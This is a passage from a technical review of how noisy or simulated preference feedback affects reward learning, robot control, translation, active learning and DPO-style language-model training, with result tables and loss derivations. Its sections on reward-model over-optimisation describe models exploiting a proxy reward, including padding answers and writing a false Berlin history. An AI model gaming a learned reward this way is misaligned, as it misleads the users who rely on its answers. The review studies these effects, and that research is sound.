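| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
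| | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

At error rates of 10% and 20%, RIME did better on every task, and by a very large margin on the button task at 20%. At 30%, it had no advantage on Quadruped and did worse on Hammer. The paper's main comparison looks more favourable to RIME because it allowed all methods at least twice as many questions once the error rate reached 20%. With twice as many questions at 30% errors, RIME scored 741 to PEBBLE's 431 on Walker and 301 to 165 on Quadruped. Filtering does not remove the need for more answers, and Cheng and colleagues list this trade-off as a limitation.

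More answers also helped less than the theory predicts. If random errors only had to be averaged out, 10,000 answers with a 40% error rate would be as informative as about 400 correct ones, and 500 answers with a 10% error rate as informative as about 320. On Walker, RIME scored 555 with the 10,000 answers and 909 with the 500. It still scored 217 with 10,000 answers that were wrong half the time and so contained no information.

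Part of the extra damage may come from the way agents learn. An agent chooses an action by the total reward it expects afterwards, so small errors in the reward model accumulate. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average error of δ per step can distort the expected total by as much as δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ at the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.99. (This γ discounts the agent's future rewards and is separate from the Myopic teacher's.) A misled agent also behaves badly, and the next round of questions uses clips of that behaviour. APRIL has no such loop, because its pool of candidate summaries is fixed before the first question.

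Noise also changed the ranking of methods in these experiments. With the perfect oracle, MRN, a method that aims to learn from fewer answers, had higher average scores than PEBBLE on Walker (914 to 877), Quadruped (683 to 620) and Hammer (67% to 37%), and tied with PEBBLE on the button task. Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, PEBBLE beat MRN on all six tasks. MRN's leads with the perfect oracle are small relative to the variation between runs, but a reversal in this direction makes sense because a method that draws more conclusions from each answer will also draw more from a wrong one.

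*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes another way to limit the effect of wrong answers. Its method builds one representation of all the preferred clips, rather than fitting pairwise comparisons, and rewards behaviour that resembles that representation, so a single wrong answer probably shifts the result only slightly. Its performance was stable from 0% to 20% errors, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% on particular datasets. However, some of those competitors did better when errors were rare, and every method got worse at 40% errors.

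*TREND* (2025) trains three reward networks that filter the answers for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. It reports high success rates on robot-arm tasks when up to 40% of the answers are wrong. The demonstrations probably explain much of this success, since they give the agent information that does not depend on the annotator's answers.

### Coarse, variable and skewed ratings

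Translation researchers have simulated errors in ratings as well as in choices. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied a system that produces one translation of a sentence, receives one score for it and is never given a correct translation. The simulated user's true score s is sentence-level BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation and runs from 0 to 1. They then distorted this score in three ways.

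Coarse ratings imitate star ratings by rounding the score to one of g + 1 levels:

$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

Skewed ratings imitate harsh or generous users by raising each score s to a power ρ, so that s′ = s^ρ. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.008 for a harsh user with ρ = 4 and 0.74 for a generous user with ρ = 0.25.

To simulate variable ratings, the researchers added normally distributed noise. They based the amount on 7,200 translations that several crowdworkers had each rated from 0 to 100, measuring how far individual ratings strayed from each translation's average. People agreed more about very good and very bad translations than about mediocre ones. The fitted standard deviation is between 6 and 7 points at an average rating of 10 or 90, and about 33 points at 50.

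With undistorted scores, one pass over roughly 165,000 sentences raised the average score by 2.82 points (out of 100) for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Coarse ratings did not reduce these gains if they had at least six levels, and even ratings of only 0 or 1 left an improvement of about a point. Most skewed ratings preserved at least 90% of the gain, and only the harshest setting reduced it severely, by 35% for Chinese. Variation at the level measured in people cut the gain by about 30% for both languages, more than the other two distortions did at realistic settings. Nguyen and colleagues write in their introduction that realistic noise does not significantly degrade the results, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% loss.

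Variation does more harm than skew because it can reverse the order of two translations, whereas a consistently harsh rater still gives the better one a higher score. The system can also adjust to a harsh rater because it compares each rating with the one it predicted. Suppose it predicts 45 and produces a translation worth 50, which it should learn to produce more often. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 33, about 44% of them will fall below 45, and each of those will teach the system to produce that translation less often.

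In a system with one user, ratings would probably vary less than in this experiment, because the crowdworkers' variation includes differences of opinion between people. But one user would also provide far fewer ratings than the about 165,000 this system received, so there would be fewer over which to average out the variation.

A later translation study used the same distortions and found that they had little effect. Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, left the translation systems unchanged and only learned which of eight to use for each sentence. The sentences came from general text, TED talks and patents. LinUCB, the most sophisticated of their three selection methods, uses features of the sentence. It reached a BLEU score of 48.9 with both exact feedback and variable ratings, 48.5 with five-level ratings and 45.2 with skewed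 ones. One simpler method scored higher with variable ratings (37.5) than with exact ones (35.0), which suggests that chance differences between runs were at least as large as the effect of the noise.

The two results are compatible because choosing among eight very different systems is much easier than making small improvements to one, so the same noise can be harmless in the first task and harmful in the second. On patents, the best of the eight systems scored 62.3, the general-purpose system 36.0 and the worst 8.4. If ratings have a standard deviation of 33 points, about 13 ratings of each system are enough for the 26-point difference between the best and the general-purpose system to equal two standard errors. A 5-point difference requires about 350 ratings of each. These figures ignore variation between sentences.

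The small loss from skewed ratings has a similar explanation. Naradowsky and colleagues describe their simulated user with a skew of 0.25 as a harsh critic, but in the original formula that value makes a user generous. If they used that formula, true scores of 0.3 and 0.6 became 0.74 and 0.88, which halves the difference between them.

### Varying the error rate in classification

In classification, an annotator assigns an item to a category, and the right answer is usually less a matter of taste. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Framework for Active Learning Methods in Entity Matching* (Meduri, Popa and colleagues, 2020) tests active learning on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a product listed by two shops. Its simulated annotator gives the wrong label with a fixed probability between 0% and 40%.

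The best learner was a random forest, a group of 20 decision trees that vote on each pair. It asks about the pairs on which the trees disagree most. When all the answers were correct, it soon outperformed an identical forest trained on randomly chosen pairs from a dataset called Abt-Buy, and it needed far fewer labels to match the other forest's result from the whole training set. When 20% of the answers were wrong, the difference between the two was insignificant. The random forest's lead over other types of classifier also disappeared at higher error rates.

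Errors also changed the effect of additional labels. More labels improved the classifier until its performance levelled off when the answers were perfect. With noisy answers, accuracy fell as labels accumulated on three of four other datasets, where stopping early would have been best, and kept rising on the fourth. Meduri and colleagues conclude that the right stopping point differs between datasets. A simulation with a perfect annotator would not show that extra labels can reduce accuracy.

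Random label errors are especially harmful in this task because true matches are rare. In Abt-Buy, about 12% of the candidate pairs are matches. If an annotator mislabels a random 20% of pairs, correctly labelled matches make up 9.6% of all pairs and non-matches mislabelled as matches make up 17.6%, so nearly two thirds of the "matches" in the training data are false. People would be unlikely to produce this pattern, since they would make most of their errors on similar products. Meduri and colleagues also call their error rule harsher than real crowdsourcing, where several workers usually label each item. The 20% figure is therefore best read as a result about uniform errors on this dataset, not as a general limit for active learning.

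Gupta, Sahu and Lin (2019), in *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing*, worked on image classification with an annotator who replaces the right label with a random wrong one at rate ε. They add a layer to the neural network to learn how often each category is mislabeled as each of the others, and remove it after training. They report significant improvements over existing active learning methods when labels are noisy.

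Gupta and colleagues also ran a small test with real crowdworkers, in which five people labelled each sound clip. For some categories, the majority was still wrong on 10% of the clips. People making independent mistakes would seldom choose the same wrong category when there are many options, so the workers probably shared some confusions. Gupta and colleagues also conclude this and warn of systematic bias, but the errors in their simulation are independent of the image. The extra layer could learn that people often confuse two categories, but not that they do so only for certain images.

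Asking the annotator for fewer labels can also limit the effect of errors. Kiyasseh, Clifton and Zhu (2020), in *SoCal*, trained a classifier of heart signals that selects whether each example is labelled by a physician or with its own prediction. They report strong performance even with a noisy annotator. This approach works best when the classifier and the annotator make mistakes on different examples. If both tend to mislabel the same heartbeats, the system will send the physician the cases on which the physician is least reliable.

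### What added errors can and cannot show

Adding errors to a simulated user is a good way to test how sensitive a method is to them. A reversal like the one between MRN and PEBBLE shows that a method depends on error-free answers. To predict performance with people, researchers must also assume that people make the same kinds of errors as the simulated user.

The error rate alone is a poor basis for such a forecast. When 40% of answers were reversed at random, RIME reached only about half of the possible score on Walker. But it learned to do backflips from 100 answers in a trial with five students, who contradicted an expert's reward formula almost as often. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the students' errors may have fallen mostly on closely matched pairs, or the formula may not have captured what the students were looking for.

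Tests of robust methods call for particular caution because the simulated errors often have the form that the method assumes. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with an older filter that discards the most surprising answers, up to 30% of them all, in an experiment where exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. RIME also assumes that wrong answers are the surprising ones, which is true of random reversals once the model has learned the general pattern but can be false of systematic errors.

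Suppose annotators like fast movement and pick the faster clip 80% of the time even when it is worse. The reward model learns to predict this, so it gives the correct answers in those comparisons a probability of only 20%. That corresponds to a surprise of 1.6, well above the final threshold of 0.97 on Walker, so RIME would throw out the correct answers and keep the biased ones.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested errors that depend on features of the clips. Earlier robust methods had done well when every answer had the same chance of being reversed. With feature-dependent errors, a leading robust method did worse, and a method with no filtering often beat it, so a researcher who tested only with uniform errors would have recommended the wrong method.

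Reversing correct answers at random, at any plausible rate, cannot reproduce some human data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as very noisy data and simulates it by reversing answers at random on a walking task, where all methods did worse as the error rate approached 50%. Guessing, however, would be wrong only half of the time. If the 60% figure is not a small-sample fluke, the annotators were consistently judging something other than the reward, and reversing all their answers would have made the dataset more accurate.

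## Simulation experiments with language models trained on preferences

Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot reply, so most researchers who train chatbots on simulated preferences use another language model to simulate the annotator, rather than ROUGE or a reward formula like those used for robots.

One common arrangement starts with a large "gold" reward model whose scores researchers treat as the truth. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those picks, then train a language model to write answers that the proxy scores highly. Finally, the gold model scores those answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early example, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs for proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

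That gold model labeled without error. The researchers had also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Because error-free labels don't show how confident the gold model was, the researchers had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards.

Over-optimisation occurs when a language model finds answers that the proxy overrates, so the proxy's score keeps rising while the true score levels off or falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula relates performance to how far training moves the model from its starting point and how much preference data the proxy learned from. The formula accounts for 97–99% of the variation in the results and still fits well when the labels are noisy. The relationship therefore keeps its shape under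 noise, but noise may still reduce performance.

### AlpacaFarm and the missing downturn

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked how inconsistent a simulated user has to be before training on its choices resembles training on people's. They prompted commercial language models to choose between two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and collected crowdworkers' choices on the same instructions.

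The simplest simulated user was GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But it was much too consistent. A single human answer differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 answer differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 answers only 10% of the time.

The researchers built a pool of 13 simulated users from three language models with different prompts. They told one simulated user to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. For training, they also replaced half of the pool's choices with coin tosses, which reverses 25% of all the choices.

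They then compared several ways of using the learned reward. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. As the learned reward kept climbing, the share of answers that beat a fixed competitor rose and then fell with labels from humans or the noisy pool, but never fell with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt.

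A researcher who relied on the consistent user simulated with GPT-4 would have optimised for too long. They would also have wrongly chosen best-of-1024 over PPO, because it looked much better in that simulation. With human labels and human judges, PPO won 55% of comparisons against the fixed competitor and best-of-1024 won 51%.

Randomly flipping labels mattered more than varying the simulated users. The pool without flipped labels showed no downturn, while flipped labels alone were enough to produce one. Dubois and colleagues tested flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these at which over-optimisation appeared.

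The flip rate was chosen to reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels, so it is a poor estimate of how often people err. The simulated pool's answers differed from the majority 26% of the time without flips and 43% with them, compared with 35% for people. A rough calculation suggests that flipping 12–14% of the labels would have matched the human figure, but even flipping 17.5% did not produce a downturn. Random inconsistency therefore probably doesn't fully explain the over-optimisation, and the extra flips may be standing in for biases that people share.

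The 2022 study of gold models found over-optimisation even with error-free labels. Its smallest proxies had 2,000 times fewer parameters than the gold model, so they could misjudge answers even when the annotator made no mistakes. With a more capable proxy, the downturn may still occur, but beyond the range that AlpacaFarm tested.

The noisy pool worked well for comparing methods. Across 11 systems, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that the researchers evaluated but did not train. The absolute scores were less accurate and were too low for the best methods. For example, PPO won 47% of comparisons in simulation and 55% with people.

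The noisy pool's errors made the simulation more realistic but also made the trained model worse, so the pool was a bad source of labels for a finished product. When people judged the results, the PPO model trained on the pool's labels won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the model before any preference training and 50% for a model trained on labels from the consistent GPT-4 user.

### How much flipped labels cost

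AlpacaFarm used only a few flip rates. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the error rate in steps from 5% to 50% in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label answers by a 770-million-parameter language model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

The experiments compared the constant and logistic noisy oracles with a Gaussian one, which adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and then picks the option with the higher total. All three oracles were adjusted to the same overall error rate.

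The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Below an error rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of label errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse at 50%.

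The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² predicts roughly this shape. Raising the error rate from 20% to 30% about doubles the number of labels needed, whereas going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

The type of oracle made no significant difference at a given error rate. This is surprising given the APRIL experiments, in which errors on close pairs seemed to do less damage than errors spread evenly. The use of win rate as the measure may partly explain the result, because it counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one.

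A difference did appear when Gao and colleagues discarded close pairs, keeping only those for which the Bradley–Terry model gave the better answer at least an 80% chance of being preferred. Although this removed more than half of the data, it improved the results with the logistic and Gaussian oracles, whose errors are concentrated in close pairs. It did not improve the results with the constant oracle, whose error rate is the same in the remaining pairs. The method looks better here than it would in practice, because the researchers calculated the chances from the gold scores, which a developer with human annotators does not have.

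### A loss that corrects for flipped labels

Instead of discarding labels, a developer can change how training uses them. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For answers a and b to the same prompt, DPO defines the estimated utility gap as

$$h = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

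Here π(a) is the probability that the model now gives to answer a, π₀(a) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The gap is positive if training has raised the probability of a by a larger factor than that of b. As in the Bradley–Terry model, 1/(1 + exp(−h)) is the estimated chance that an annotator prefers a. The loss is

$$L(a \succ b) = -\ln\frac{1}{1+\exp(-h)}$$

Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, averaged over all the labels. If a share e of the labels is reversed at random, the average is wrong. The corrected loss, called rDPO, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

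$$\hat{L}(a \succ b) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(a \succ b) - e\,L(b \succ a)}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, suppose the annotator really prefers a. The label is correct with probability 1 − e, and training then uses the expression above. With probability e the label is reversed, and training uses the same expression with a and b swapped. On average, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)^2 L(a \succ b) - e(1-e)L(b \succ a) + e(1-e)L(b \succ a) - e^2 L(a \succ b)}{1-2e}$$

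The two middle terms cancel, leaving L(a ≻ b) multiplied by (1 − e)² − e². This factor equals 1 − 2e, so it cancels the denominator. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average equals the loss a correct label would have given.

For example, if a model gives response a an 80% chance of being preferred, the loss for a correct label is 0.22. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.24 for a correct label and 2.07 for a reversed one. Their average, weighted by 80% and 20%, is again 0.22. The correction removes the bias but makes each label's contribution more variable, because the corrected values are much further apart than the uncorrected ones (0.22 and 1.61).

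### When the assumed error rate is wrong

The correction needs a value for e, and developers rarely know it. Suppose they assume a rate ê while the true rate is e. Repeating the calculation gives an average loss of

$$(1-r)\,L(a \succ b) + r\,L(b \succ a), \qquad r = \frac{e-\hat{e}}{1-2\hat{e}}$$

This is ordinary DPO with an error rate of r. If 20% of labels are wrong but the developers assume 10%, r is 12.5%, so the correction removes only part of the effect of the wrong labels.

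If the true error rate is 10% and the assumed rate is 20%, r is −17%. When r is negative, widening the estimated gap always lowers the average loss, so the loss has no minimum. This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous. Suppose annotators prefer a 91% of the time and a faulty interface then reverses 10% of their answers. The observed share is 83%, and correcting it for a flip rate of 20% gives 105%, which no finite gap can produce.

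Error rates that vary between pairs cause both problems at once. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong on half of the pairs and none are wrong on the other half. The average error rate is 20%, but correcting with ê = 0.2 leaves r at +33% on the first half and −33% on the second. The model learns too little from the hard pairs and becomes overconfident about the easy ones. If annotators err on close pairs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the original loss already accounts for those mistakes, and any correction exaggerates the gaps between responses.

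### Tests of the correction and two rivals

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a model that completes film reviews, treating a sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth. After they reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, plain DPO reached an average positivity of 0.88 out of 1. rDPO, the corrected version, reached 0.99, the same as plain DPO with clean labels.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and then flipped labels uniformly at a known rate. On real dialogue data, where the rate was unknown, they tried several values and got the best results with 10%. rDPO's advantage over DPO was smaller on this data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51% and DPO by 46%.

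A competing loss, UDPO, comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. If P is the model's estimated chance that the labelled answer is really better, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$-\ln\left[(1-\hat{e})P + \hat{e}(1-P)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing that label, allowing for a possible flip. Chowdhury's paper contains the same formula but rejects it as biased, which is true in the sense that its average does not equal the clean loss. The formula is also unbiased in the sense Wang and colleagues use, because the model that minimises it has the correct preferences when the assumed flip rate is right.

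rDPO and UDPO treat labels that contradict the model's estimate very differently. Suppose the estimate strongly contradicts a label, with a gap of −5, and the assumed error rate is 20%. The label pushes the gap with a strength of 0.99 in plain DPO, 1.33 in rDPO and 0.02 in UDPO, so UDPO in effect ignores such labels.

Wang and colleagues also prove that UDPO finds the right solution even if the assumed flip rate is too high, so developers would not need to estimate it precisely. However, the proof assumes that the true preference in every pair is certain. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the developers assume a flip rate of 40%, the loss treats the other 30% as flips, and the model learns the preference as unanimous.

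Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss that works without knowing the error rate. Their sigmoid loss is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer labelled as better. The losses for the two possible labels add up to 1, so flipping a share e of labels changes the average loss from s to (1 − 2e)s + e. The same model minimises both as long as e is below one half. However, the loss can recover only which answer is better, not by how much, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors that depend on the content of the answers.

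Both studies tested rDPO on the same dialogue dataset with versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model but reached different conclusions about whether it works. The table shows win rates judged by a language model.

| Study | Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| | rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| | UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
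| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| | rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| | Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |

Wang and colleagues found that rDPO recovers most of the performance DPO loses when preference labels are flipped, but it made no difference in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, even though they gave it the exact rate of the flips they had added. DPO lost only 5 points in their experiment at a flip rate of 40%, compared with 16 in Wang and colleagues', so rDPO had less to recover.

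Differences in training probably explain much of this. Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately, while Nishimori and colleagues used the same β for all of them and trained for one pass through the data. At the start of training, every estimated gap is zero, so rDPO takes the same steps as DPO, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e). Common training algorithms rescale their steps automatically, which cancels most of this factor's effect. The two methods diverge only after the model has moved well away from its starting point.

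Another experiment in the Nishimori paper fits this explanation. A small network learned to compare handwritten digits by going through 10,000 pairs 100 times. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 90% to 58% with the loss that DPO uses and from 91% to 69% with the sigmoid loss. Flipped labels did far more harm here than in the single pass over the dialogue data, although the network and the task also differed.

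The results from Wang and colleagues also warrant some caution. Their rDPO did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with none, and another method, IPO, improved by almost 4 points. Flipped labels should not help, so differences of a few points may be chance. On Reddit summaries, both corrected losses beat DPO by about 14 points with no labels flipped. The original labels certainly contain errors, but a gain of that size could also come from the losses' general effect on training.

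It is also unclear whether larger models tolerate more wrong labels. In one of Wang's tests, a reward model chose the best of 20 answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate fell by about 10 points for a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 18 to 20 for one with 1.7 billion. On the dialogue data, the smaller model's choices won only 44% of the time, so picking an answer without it would have been better. But the two models come from different families (Llama and Qwen), so size may not explain the difference. Larger models could be more or less tolerant, since they may recognise the general pattern sooner but can also memorise more of the individual mistakes. A convincing test would train several sizes from one family on the same flipped labels, for both short and long periods.

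### Errors that depend on the pair

Real labels can be wrong in ways that random label flips do not reproduce. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labeled as preferred begins with the correct number, 13, but continues with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The paper's method, which estimates how trustworthy each label is, gave this label about a 4% probability of being correct.

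*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that most corrections assume a uniform error rate, although complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from features of the text. This avoids overcorrecting the easy pairs if the features predict mistakes. If they instead predict unusual tastes, the method will treat a minority's preferences as errors.

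When label errors run in a consistent direction, a method designed to tolerate noise can do worse than a standard one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. With random flips, Dr.DPO had beaten DPO in every comparison that Wang and colleagues ran. The paper's own method, GAPO, limits the influence of pairs whose ranking could be reversed by a small change in the model. Its performance declined gradually under both kinds of error.

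Training can also amplify a mild bias. When a reward model has learned to associate length with quality, training on its scores pushes the language model to lengthen every answer, including those that were already long enough. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and after 40 steps of PPO on their labels, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683. The simulated users had almost the same preference (64%), and 80 steps of training on their labels produced answers averaging 863 characters.

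Some of that length was probably useful, but not all of it. For example, when asked who made Berlin, the original model replied that the German people did. The model trained on simulated preferences wrote a long, false history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium".

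## Trials in which people gave the feedback

People in a live trial bring their own mistakes, habits and tastes, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides what kinds of mistakes the user makes. For their 2019 article, Gao and colleagues ran a live trial of APRIL in which people answered the system's questions themselves. In their 2018 evaluation, the system had learned from a perfect oracle, and people had only judged the resulting summaries.

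### Ten questions for seven readers

Seven native or fluent English speakers from the researchers' university used APRIL on three news topics. For each topic, they read some background, answered ten questions and then chose between two summaries, one that APRIL had written using their answers and one that it had written using only its fixed formula.

| Topic | People who preferred the summary based on their answers | Prediction of the fitted simulated user | Average change in utility |
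|---|---|---|---|
| Closing of Checkpoint Charlie | 85.7% (6 of 7) | 65.9% | +1.65 |
| Impeachment of President Clinton | 71.4% (5 of 7) | 60.7% | +1.08 |
| John Lennon | 57.1% (4 of 7) | 42.6% | −0.75 |

The predictions come from a simulated user that judged only the final pairs of summaries, which the system had produced from people's answers. The comparison therefore tests whether the fitted curve predicts people's final choices. It does not test whether ten simulated answers teach the system as much as ten human ones.

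Readers preferred the summary based on their answers in 15 of the 21 choices. If they had been choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That calculation assumes the choices were independent, but they came from only seven people.

On the Lennon topic, the summaries based on people's answers had a lower average utility, yet four of the seven readers preferred them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ROUGE and what the readers wanted. If they are right, a simulation scored with ROUGE would have shown that the questions made the summaries worse, even though most readers thought the questions had helped.

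However, chance could explain the result. If each reader had a 42.6% chance of preferring the summary based on their answers, as the fitted curve predicts, four or more of seven readers would still prefer it about a third of the time. It would take roughly 90 readers to distinguish a true rate of 57% from one of 43% with reasonable confidence.

### APRIL against SPPI

For the second experiment, two more people answered ten questions on each topic from SPPI, the older system. Gao and colleagues paired the six resulting summaries with six APRIL summaries from the first experiment. The seven participants then picked the better summary in each pair and rated both from 1 to 5.

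| Topic | People who preferred APRIL | Prediction of the fitted simulated user | Average rating, APRIL | Average rating, SPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint Charlie | 50% | 40.2% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Clinton | 82% | 75.3% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Lennon | 75% | 60.4% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

APRIL's ratings were significantly higher on the Clinton and Lennon topics. The researchers suggest that both systems can summarise a single short event, such as the closing of Checkpoint Charlie, but that APRIL is better at summarising several events or a long period.

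Seven people each judged two pairs per topic, giving 14 judgements. The reported 82% and 75% correspond to 11.5 and 10.5 of these, so the researchers presumably counted a tie as half. The result for each topic depends on only two SPPI summaries, so one person who answered SPPI's questions carelessly could have affected half of the judgements. Most participants were judging summaries that APRIL had adapted to somebody else, so the experiment tests general quality more than personalisation.

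Still, APRIL came out ahead of SPPI overall, as it had in the simulations with perfect and noisy users.

### Correlations from three points

Gao and colleagues also correlated the simulated user's predictions with people's choices. The correlation across topics was .953 in the first experiment and .974 in the second, which they say confirms that the simulated user is valid.

This claim is too strong, because each correlation rests on only three points. With three points, a correlation has to exceed .997 to be significant at the 5% level. The reported p-values are .197 and .145, so unrelated numbers would produce correlations this strong about one time in five and one time in seven. Across all six pairs of percentages in the two tables, the correlation is about .86, lower than in either experiment alone. That would be significant if the six pairs were independent, but they share topics, readers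 and some summaries.

Predictions can correlate highly with people's choices and still contain a consistent error. The fitted simulated user ordered the topics correctly in both the first and second experiments, but in all six comparisons people favoured APRIL's interactive summary more often than predicted, by 7 to 20 percentage points.

### Star ratings from shoppers

A much larger trial, in translation, clearly failed. The shopping site eBay translates product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers can move the mouse over a title to see the original and give the translation one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to improve a translation model with 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles, in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018).

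Their simplest method makes highly rated translations more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. It maximises

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(r_h - \bar r)\,\bar p(y_h \mid x_h)$$

where H is the number of rated translations, r_h is the rating of translation y_h for title x_h, and r̄ is the average rating so far. The last factor is the probability that the model gives to this translation, relative to the others in the same training batch.

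The model scored 28.38 on BLEU (here out of 100) before training on the star ratings and 28.19 afterwards. It also scored 28.19 when the researchers randomised the ratings, so the real ratings were no more useful than random ones. A more elaborate method, which also learned a reward model from the ratings, reached only 28.41.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate the translations with five stars, and its score rose by six points to 34.35. Training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and training on all the translations gave 34.47. These differences were not significant. The model had improved because it saw eBay's own translations of product titles, which it had never seen before. Without the random selection for comparison, the gain would have looked like a benefit of human feedback.

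To find out what was wrong with the ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the translations. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the shoppers'. Shoppers gave the translated title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0 stars, while the experts gave it 4.66. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, the picture or their purchase.

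The experts hardly agreed with one another either, with a kappa of 0.12, so the shoppers were not the only cause of the low correlation. Product titles are often strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a good translation would be.

Shoppers' clicks were more useful. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English and the titles of the matching products back into Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected titles that shoppers clicked on and rewarded the model for using words from the shopper's original query. The share of matching words was 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the same translations without this reward. The BLEU score rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so the clicks mainly helped with the search task.

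### Ratings of 800 translations

In the study of translation raters described earlier, Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a model with the ratings. They repeated the training on the same 800 translations with simulated feedback, calculated without error from reference translations. The model scored 27.0 BLEU before training.

| Source of feedback | Scores used directly | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on pairs |
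|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 27.5 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Human | 27.5 | 28.1 | 27.8 |

In this study, the number of ratings affected the gain far more than the mistakes in them. With a reward model trained on scores, human feedback raised BLEU by 1.1 points, and the same amount of error-free simulated feedback raised it by 1.2, so the simulation overstated the gain very little. When the researchers gave the system unlimited simulated scores, BLEU rose to 32.5, five times the gain from human feedback.

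One reason for the good result is that the researchers averaged the ratings of many people. If k raters each make independent errors and their agreement is α, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Agreement between the raters was 0.28 after adjusting for harsh and generous scorers. Averaging 16 such ratings would cancel out most of the individual errors and give a reliability of about 0.86, but a system that serves a single user cannot average across raters.

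To keep the reward models from memorising the small set of ratings, the researchers also trained them on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which made up about four fifths of the training batches. The human and simulated versions therefore shared most of their training data, which would bring their results closer together. The main results include no reward model trained on the automatic scores alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.1 points came from people's ratings.

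### Why 800 ratings worked and 148,000 did not

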